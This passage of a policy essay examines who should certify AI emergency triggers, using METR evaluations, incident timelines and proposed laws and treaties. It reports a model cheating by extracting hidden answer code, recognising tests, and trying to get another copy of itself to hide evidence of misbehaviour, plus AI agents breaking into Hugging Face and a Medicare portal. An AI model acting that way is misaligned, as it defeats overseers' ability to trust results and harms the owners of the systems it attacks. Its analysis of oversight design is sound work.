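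The interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the data don't settle whether the pace of research has doubled. AI may also have caused only part of the increase. If it caused 60 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.54 times the old rate, which would not meet the trigger. At the top of the interval, the same share gives about 2.08, which would meet it. The tests also cover well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on the open-ended parts of research.

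I think a certifier could defend either finding on this evidence, so the decision would depend on the standard of proof. If the trigger had to be more likely met than not, the certifier would probably not declare an emergency. A certifier who considered a missed alarm nine times as harmful as a false one would need only a 10 per cent probability, and so would declare an emergency.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's own finding. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from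 figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate but gave readers little sense of how close the figure was or how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own view, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

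The public cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. METR concedes in its summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

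METR's assessment also covers only one company. To certify a trigger about "AI research" in general, the certifier would need the same data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, collected in the same way. Otherwise it could make findings only about developers that had shared their data.

### Results that depend on the assessor's choices

A certifier with access to a model may still not get a clear result. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

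| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Each treatment is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown whether it can do the task, though finding the answer in hidden code takes some skill. Discarding the attempts avoids the question but left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

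METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may be right, but an official certifier would need a second way of measuring that it could carry out itself, so that it would not have to rely on the developer's numbers if the first failed.

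The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. It passes the test to the model and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with the second, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness, far above its best result with the first.

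OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and showed that the model did much better with its reasoning retained. ARC Prize now publishes both results, because the standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other setup shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

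Whether the model met a legal threshold of, say, 80 per cent on this test would have depended on the harness. For a trigger about danger, the higher score is the better guide, since anyone misusing a model will choose whatever software gets the most out of it. For a trigger about pace, keeping the same harness matters more, because a developer that changed harness halfway through a series of tests could appear to have doubled its rate of progress when only the software had improved.

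Journalists have already made this kind of mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press, including TNW itself, widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower score came from the standard harness.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw substantial awareness of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could show a certifier less ability, or better conduct, than it would in ordinary use.

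METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection, and a clean test result would then be hard to interpret. METR argues that resolving this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testing a model shortly before release can't replace. The certifier would have to compare the model's conduct in tests with records of its everyday work inside the company.

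### How long do outsiders wait?

A certifier can only act on what it knows, and in 2026 outsiders usually learned of important events weeks or months later.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI traced it to its agents | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and 26 August, when outside investigators reported |
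| OpenAI's agents access a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government |
| Anthropic's models possibly cross its early-warning threshold | By 15 July | August, as a possibility in the private report | 5 November, when METR published its review |

The Hugging Face case was the fastest, mainly because the victim noticed. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A rule requiring developers to report what they knew would have made no difference during those four days. The outside reports came 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack and 46 days after it began.

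In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI raised the alarm in time, and the Australian government did not learn of the access to the portal for 84 days. If OpenAI first learned of it in August, it took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. A strict reporting deadline would have removed most of the second delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first. For comparison, OpenAI assessed and released Astra in about a third of the full 84 days.

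Unlike the other delays, the third arose because METR needed time to do the work. But its verdict on the July models appeared 113 days later, when Anthropic had trained two more. Similarly, in the spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither the report nor the review applied to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. An assessment that starts from scratch each time will usually describe a model that is no longer the newest.

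### Access, reports and staff

For the research trigger, a certifier would need a right to roughly the access METR had at Anthropic. That means test scores for every model, released or not, with the harness and settings used; figures for computing power; records showing who or what did the work; and permission to interview staff in private. It would also need to run its own tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. The raw reasoning matters most for detecting when a model cheats or recognises that it is being tested, which a final score can hide.

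The certifier must also be able to publish its finding without permission. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential details. Even so, METR warns readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

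Regular reports would shorten the wait. A developer could send the certifier the same few measurements every month, with definitions fixed in advance, and give notice before changing a test or harness. Anthropic already plans to publish its index regularly. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that OpenAI has also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and released six at once. But both companies choose what to include and can stop publishing when they like.

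Incidents need a separate, much faster rule. The developer should have to notify the certifier as soon as it suspects that its system was responsible, because proof can take weeks. It should notify the owner of the affected system at the same time. A deadline of a few days would have been realistic in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI identified its agents within a week of the attack's end. Regulators would also need access to monitoring records, because otherwise a developer with poor monitoring would have the least to report.

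The certifier would need engineers who can repeat a test and read through a model's attempts for signs of cheating, statisticians who can separate a trend from noise, and investigators who can compare internal records with what managers say. It would also need a computing budget. Running Astra through one set of puzzles at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses cost about $359,000 at the prices ARC Prize lists.

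Some of these people should work inside the companies permanently, as bank examiners in effect do, so that they already know the data when a question arises. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators could provide this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators will come from several organisations and have access to systems and data comparable to what employees have.

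### Secrecy and security

Developers have reasons to withhold this evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

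The roadmap argument is a strong reason not to publish the details, but it is not a reason to keep them from a certifier, and Anthropic did show them to METR. The same redaction can protect both the public and the company's profits, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to a particular passage. Someone other than the developer could decide what to withhold, after hearing the developer's objections. A second team with the same access could then check the certifier's reasoning on the public's behalf, which would partly substitute for publishing the evidence.

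Access also creates a security risk, since a thief could bribe or hack anyone who can reach an unreleased model. But most of the evidence on research speed consists of scores, totals and records, which a certifier can read on the company's premises. The certifier can also test a model without holding a copy, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely through an interface that OpenAI controlled.

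After an incident, a developer may fear that early publicity would help attackers before anyone has fixed the weakness. That can justify a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the government whose portal is involved, because the government can't protect the portal until it knows about the incident.

METR makes the best case for keeping outside evaluation voluntary. It thinks evaluators and developers can work out better methods without the friction of formal oversight, and companies may well be more open with evaluators they have invited than with inspectors. This seems right while the methods are still as unsettled as the time-horizon figures suggest. But OpenAI, in its account of its progress towards automated research, promises to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, and writes that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Voters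 and legislators cannot make an informed choice if the company can withhold the information, and an evaluator who is there by invitation cannot insist on seeing it.

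## How independent, fast and expert must a certifier of AI triggers be?

A law could give an outside certifier the right to see a developer's evidence. Lawmakers would still have to decide who that certifier is, and several well-known proposals for AI triggers leave the choice open.

### Conditions without a certifier

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have safeguards in place, or stop, once a model crosses a capability threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example about weapons of mass destruction, in which "a company or regulator" identifies the ability that acts as a tripwire. A company may lose money when its model crosses a tripwire, but a regulator does not, so the same commitment could be strict or nearly empty depending on which of them applies it.

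*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models show what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. According to the post, models have since done such things or nearly done them, yet development continued. Nobody made that promise, and people in 2020 might have chosen a poor trigger. But a commitment like this would need a certifier to decide whether "nearly" is enough, because each side can read the word the way it prefers.

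Calls for red lines list things that no AI system should do or be able to do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, covers self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception. The line on deception is the hardest to police because it forbids a system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. Such a system could also mislead its testers, so a certifier who relied on ordinary tests would probably clear it.

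A later campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks for clear and verifiable thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative. A vaguer red line leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides whether a model has crossed it.

The 2026 appeals to slow down also raise the question of who decides. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi supports building that ability now and treats whether to use it as a separate question. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Someone would have to measure that gap, which gets harder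 the further a model is ahead of its examiners.

### Who would decide under the more specific proposals

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers pause if tests show that their models have dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves when to pause, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or face a legal duty to test and pause. Only the version with the auditor clearly stops developers from judging their own test results. A legal duty makes it riskier to ignore a bad result, but the developer may still decide whether the result is bad.

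Some American bills would give the decision to the executive. Under a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would apparently also decide when an emergency existed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the department's secretary would adjust every year. Work on those systems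 would stop until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The pause would begin without any certification, but its end would depend partly on hiring, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly filling them with friends of the industry.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that relies on a judge. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the procedure:

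1. Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department registry assess AI companies. The companies may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent threat must tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides.

The threat must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or severe injury of more than 50 people, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other department or official could suspend a model.

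A federal judge is independent and experienced in weighing disputed evidence, and the Chicago National Guard case showed that a trial court can act within five days. But the word "imminent" suits an attack much better than a slow build-up. If AI is speeding up AI research, the danger may grow every month without catastrophe ever being imminent. The executive has also recently restricted access to Anthropic's models without a judge. Export controls stopped access to two models on 12 June, and access returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

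Anthropic's chief executive went further in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators embedded in each company confirm that it takes enough time to make its models safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both their release and their training.

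Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a "qualified agency" could extend it. The wait would begin without anyone having to decide that the model was dangerous, which is the most contested decision. Somebody would still have to decide whether a model was "significantly more capable", and the agency would have to decide whether the wait had been long enough.

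Other proposals rely on experts. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) suggests that a panel of experts confirm when AI has met technical benchmarks indicating that progress is about to accelerate sharply. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and hold an international convention. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers that the government enforce a limit on risk, with third-party assessors estimating the level of risk. The group concedes that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do competently.

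Draft treaties tend to create an organisation and make it responsible for the thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) left the organisation to later negotiations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more specific. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, has authority over verification and amendments, while a technical body updates the thresholds. Under *Article III* of another draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, all the parties elect a council, which reports compliance matters to them.

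*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead recommends a treaty based on computing power. Its summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, says developers above a set level would face audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes "with authority to pause". This would be a large change, since Britain's institute now needs a company's agreement to test an unreleased model. The institutes would also both certify an emergency and hold the power to act on it.

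### Should the power-holder certify?

Speed is the best argument for letting whoever holds the emergency powers decide whether an emergency has occurred. OpenAI's agents completed their attack on Hugging Face in about two days. In June Amodei complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", and in September he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. A minister who must persuade a committee before ordering a shutdown could be too late. The minister may also have intelligence that the committee cannot see. President Trump takes the most extreme version of this position. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

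This gives up protection against the president's own opinions, which can cause either kind of error. Trump has also called the idea that AI will take over a hoax. A president who believes that is unlikely to certify a trigger based on the risk of AI takeover, whatever the test results. Another president might certify that a company had met the trigger because he disliked its owner.

The speed argument is also weaker than it seems. A developer can switch off its own model in minutes without anyone certifying an emergency, so certification matters mainly when the developer does not want to stop. An official who must act within hours needs a power that lasts for days, but not the authority to make the final decision on whether the trigger was met.

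### Should the certifier be independent?

Developers and governments both have a stake in whether an AI trigger is certified as met. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its market value soon settled at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A finding that keeps its best model off the market could cost shareholders a great deal. A government may want the same model for its army, or fear falling behind a rival state.

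Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run from November to January shows why a company's word is not enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough to resume. The article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But outsiders cannot tell whether the reason for the delay has been resolved.

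Critics of an independent regulator worry about who controls it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules to suit themselves. Independence makes these worries harder to dismiss, because voters cannot easily remove a regulator protected from political pressure.

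A sensible reply is to limit the body's powers. It could rule on one defined trigger for a limited period, give reasons and face appeal to a court. The power to make a finding about one model is much narrower than the power to run an industry, although a company whose model is halted might find the effect just as severe.

### Should technical experts decide?

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, deciding how to count the model's cheating required technical training. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, auditors would also have to work out which uses of AI inside a company were automating research, and few ministers or judges could check their work.

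Experts have no special authority over how much danger the public should accept. The project's example is a rule that each company must cause less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company that used its full allowance every month would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, since 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11. A statistician can calculate that figure but is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether it is tolerable. Nobody can check estimates of existential risk against past outcomes either, as they can with weather forecasts.

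The usual answer is that legislators would set the threshold and experts would only measure. This works if the measurement falls clearly on one side of the threshold, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic did not. A law that leaves the decision to experts should therefore set the standard of proof as well as the threshold, because otherwise the experts will make policy when they choose that standard.

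### Should elected bodies decide?

Halting a leading model could delay medical research, put people out of work and give another country an advantage. Citizens disagree about how to weigh those losses against a small chance of disaster, and in a democracy they normally settle such disagreements through people they can vote out. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

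A legislature is slow and lacks much of the expertise needed to certify an AI trigger. Its members also tend to respond to harm they can see, but they can't tell that a test result is dangerous until someone explains it, and the explanation may be secret.

Supporters of a ban can argue that a legislature need not understand each result if it decides the principle in advance, but someone must still determine whether a particular system falls under the ban. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly breach some of the bill's provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison, so a court would probably have to examine closely any finding that a system meets this description.

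### A constructed scenario

The following case is invented, and its timetables are assumptions, with real cases as a guide where there are any.

Suppose a law requires a developer to stop using a model, except for safety work, if the model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The threshold is 12 successes in 20 attack exercises. On day 0, a company's unreleased model succeeds in 14. Engineers suspect that it found the answers in leftover files in five of these, which would reduce the total to nine. Repeating the exercises properly takes ten days. The company plans to let the model help build its successor from day 14 and to release the current model on day 45.

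| Design | Outsiders learn of the result | Compulsory halt starts | Last decision | If the decision-maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Day 25, if at all | Day 25 | Day 25 | The model goes into use |
| Standing expert panel | Day 3 | Day 20 | Day 20 | The model goes into use |
| Legislative confirmation | Day 3 | Day 7 | About day 30 | The halt continues once a minister has declared it |
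| Two-stage rule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 20 | The halt ends on day 30 |

Under **self-certification**, staff report the result on day 1 and finish new tests on day 11. Managers then study the evidence and decide on day 25, which is as long as OpenAI took with Astra. A careful company would keep the model idle until then. A less careful one could start using it on day 14 and have 11 days of research from it by the time of the finding. The likely error is a missed alarm, or a finding delayed until the safeguards are ready. The process is weakest when managers meet to decide whether the five doubtful successes count, because nobody outside the company knows they had a choice.

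The law requires the company to notify a **standing expert panel** by day 3. Evaluators already working inside the company repeat the tests between days 5 and 15, and the panel rules on day 20. By then the model may have worked on its successor for six days. The timetable depends on those evaluators already being in place, just as the American bank rescue of 2023 depended on examiners who already knew the banks. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 78 days. If the panel took as long after being notified, it might rule on day 81, more than a month after the model's release.

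The panel may miss the crossing if it relies on the company's files, or wrongly find one if it fears blame and counts successes that it should have rejected. The company could influence the panel through appointments or the promise of later jobs, or more easily by writing a notice on day 3 that makes the result sound routine.

**Legislative confirmation.** A minister receives the notice on day 3 and declares the trigger met on day 7. That declaration stops the model before it starts work on its successor. Legislators attend closed briefings and vote at about day 30 on whether to uphold or end the declaration. If they are on holiday, or their leaders do not schedule a vote, the halt continues.

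Missed alarms are the main danger here, because if the minister declares nothing, the legislature has nothing to confirm. A false alarm could also last too long, because a loyal majority may prefer not to embarrass the minister even if the new tests show only nine successes. An interested party would therefore try to influence the minister first, and then whoever controls the legislature's calendar. The minister's officials would also write most of the briefing that members rely on when they vote.

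Under the two-stage rule, embedded evaluators see the result on day 1 and make a provisional finding on day 2 because they cannot rule out that the trigger has been met. The company must then keep the model away from customers and not use it to work on its successor, but safety tests continue. The finding lapses on day 30 unless a standing panel confirms that the trigger has more likely than not been met. The new tests are ready on day 12, and the panel rules on day 20.

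If the model really managed only nine exercises, the company has lost six days, because it didn't plan to use the model before day 14. If the model crosses the threshold in the new tests, it will not have worked on its successor. If the panel fails to rule, the company has lost 16 days and can go ahead with the question unsettled.

The two standards of proof follow a suggestion in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) that a developer should have to report an ability well before it reaches the level that requires a pause. A low first standard will produce many false alarms, which is tolerable if each takes up only a week or two.

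Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, offer some evidence that such halts would slow AI progress only a little. They used an existing forecasting model to estimate the effect of keeping each new frontier AI out of research for a fixed time. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers carried on with the previous AI, which was almost as good. If that is right, a provisional halt would also protect less than its supporters might hope. The estimates come from a single model, so they are only a rough guide.

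A developer's best way to defeat the two-stage rule is to delay the evidence until day 30, so the clock should stop while the panel waits for data it has requested. The evaluators could also abuse the rule by repeating the same provisional finding each month, so a second finding should require new evidence. The panel may also go along with a halt that is already public, as WHO's committee may have done with the Ebola declaration of May 2026.

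The two-stage rule does best in this scenario partly because ten days of testing is enough to answer the question. If the trigger were a doubling in the pace of research, 30 days would probably be too short, and cases would lapse before anyone reached a finding. None of the four designs would be fast enough for a model that was already attacking other computers.

### When the certifier is silent or blocked

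Every design needs a rule for what happens if the certifier does nothing, and that rule will favour somebody. Under Amodei's waiting period, a model could start work on its successor after 60 to 90 days if the agency did nothing, whereas inaction by the department under the Sanders–Casar bill would prolong the pause. Companies would therefore gain from a weak agency under the waiting period but lose from one under the bill, which could affect how hard they lobbied over its budget.

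Letting a halt lapse by default guards against government misuse, but it could also let a developer end the halt by obstructing the certifier. A law can address both risks by letting the halt lapse if the panel had the evidence and did not rule, but not if the company withheld evidence. For an attack in progress, lawmakers could copy Germany's deemed finding and treat the trigger as met from the moment the attack began. The company would have to shut the model down at once and could contest the shutdown afterwards.

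### Who may ask for a ruling, and who hears the reasons

If only the developer could refer a case, the certifier would have to wait for it to do so, just as the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had nothing to examine until OpenAI made a claim. Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to add. Employees should also be able to refer cases, since they often learn of a result first, as should anyone whose systems a model has attacked. A rival company may have good information but might also want to delay a competitor, so it should have to submit evidence, and the certifier should be free to reject a weak request quickly. A minority of legislators could also be allowed to refer cases, as in France, in case the government chose not to.

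Published reasons matter most when the certifier decides not to certify, because there may otherwise be no record of that decision. The certifier should state which part of the condition the model failed to meet, how likely it thinks a crossing is and whether any member disagreed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would decide whether a company's risk report was good enough, and worries that companies could write one report for the law and rely on another. If the certifier has to name the records it used, a company will find it harder to keep two versions.

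### Choosing, paying and removing members

Anthropic's draft bill forbids paying evaluators according to their results. Truthout still sees a conflict of interest in letting companies pay their evaluators, and the ban does not fully remove it if a company can also choose its evaluator, because a firm known for finding problems may get less work. If a levy on all large developers funded the evaluations and a public body assigned the evaluators, companies would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. The levy could also pay for the certifier's computing.

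Several bodies could appoint the members, who would serve one fixed term and lose their seats only for misconduct. Banning them from working for a developer for some years afterwards would further protect their independence. But AI companies pay very well, and many of the people able to read the evidence have worked for one or hope to, so a strict ban on ties to developers will exclude or deter some of the best candidates. It may be wiser to accept former employees, exclude them from cases about their old company, and apply the strict ban only to jobs they take after their term.

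An evaluator's access needs similar protection. If the company can shut her out for asking awkward questions, she has little independence, even if her contract protects her pay. thezvi reports that companies promised embedded evaluators full employee-like access but have not given it, because they also want to protect trade secrets.

### Who certifies the end?

Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds, so somebody must determine whether they have. The developer knows the most about its safeguards and should have to show that they work, but it has too much to gain from resuming to make that decision itself. A body created only to manage AI emergencies is also a poor choice because it may lose staff and importance when the emergency ends. The standing panel in the two-stage rule has less reason to prolong a halt if it also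 has other work. For long halts, an elected body should have to vote on each renewal, perhaps with a larger majority required each time, as Ackerman proposed.

Ending an international halt is more difficult. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes between an agreement ending because it has achieved its purpose and a state leaving before then, and argues that states should design the agreement to make the first outcome more likely. The halt in MIRI's draft agreement could last for decades. If both the United States and China had to agree that superintelligence had become safe to build, either could prolong the halt, and a state that tired of waiting might leave.

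### Accepting a rival's findings

A state will doubt a rival's claim that the rival's own models are harmless, but it has much less reason to doubt a rival's finding that a trigger has been met at one of the rival's own companies, because that finding goes against the rival's interests. States could begin by accepting each other's positive findings and responding to them, for example by checking their own comparable models. A finding that no trigger has been met needs more support. Mixed teams could run the same tests with the same software in both countries and exchange the raw results, so that each government's experts could draw their own conclusions.

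Thresholds would also have to change as AI improved. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in limits on their use and concludes that countries would have to renegotiate the related thresholds continuously. A joint technical body could propose new thresholds, but each state would still have to accept them. The hardware could not stop a country that makes its own chips from producing some without the limits.

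Finke describes proposals that avoid the need for acceptance by giving each signatory keys to the others' AI infrastructure, so that it could halt development by withholding its key. Any state could then act on its own finding within minutes, and an emergency would be missed only if every key-holder missed it. But one government's mistake or bad faith could stop everyone's work, and a state that feared this would have a strong reason to build computers outside the system. The agreement could instead let a key-holder impose only a short halt, which would lapse unless the joint body confirmed the finding.
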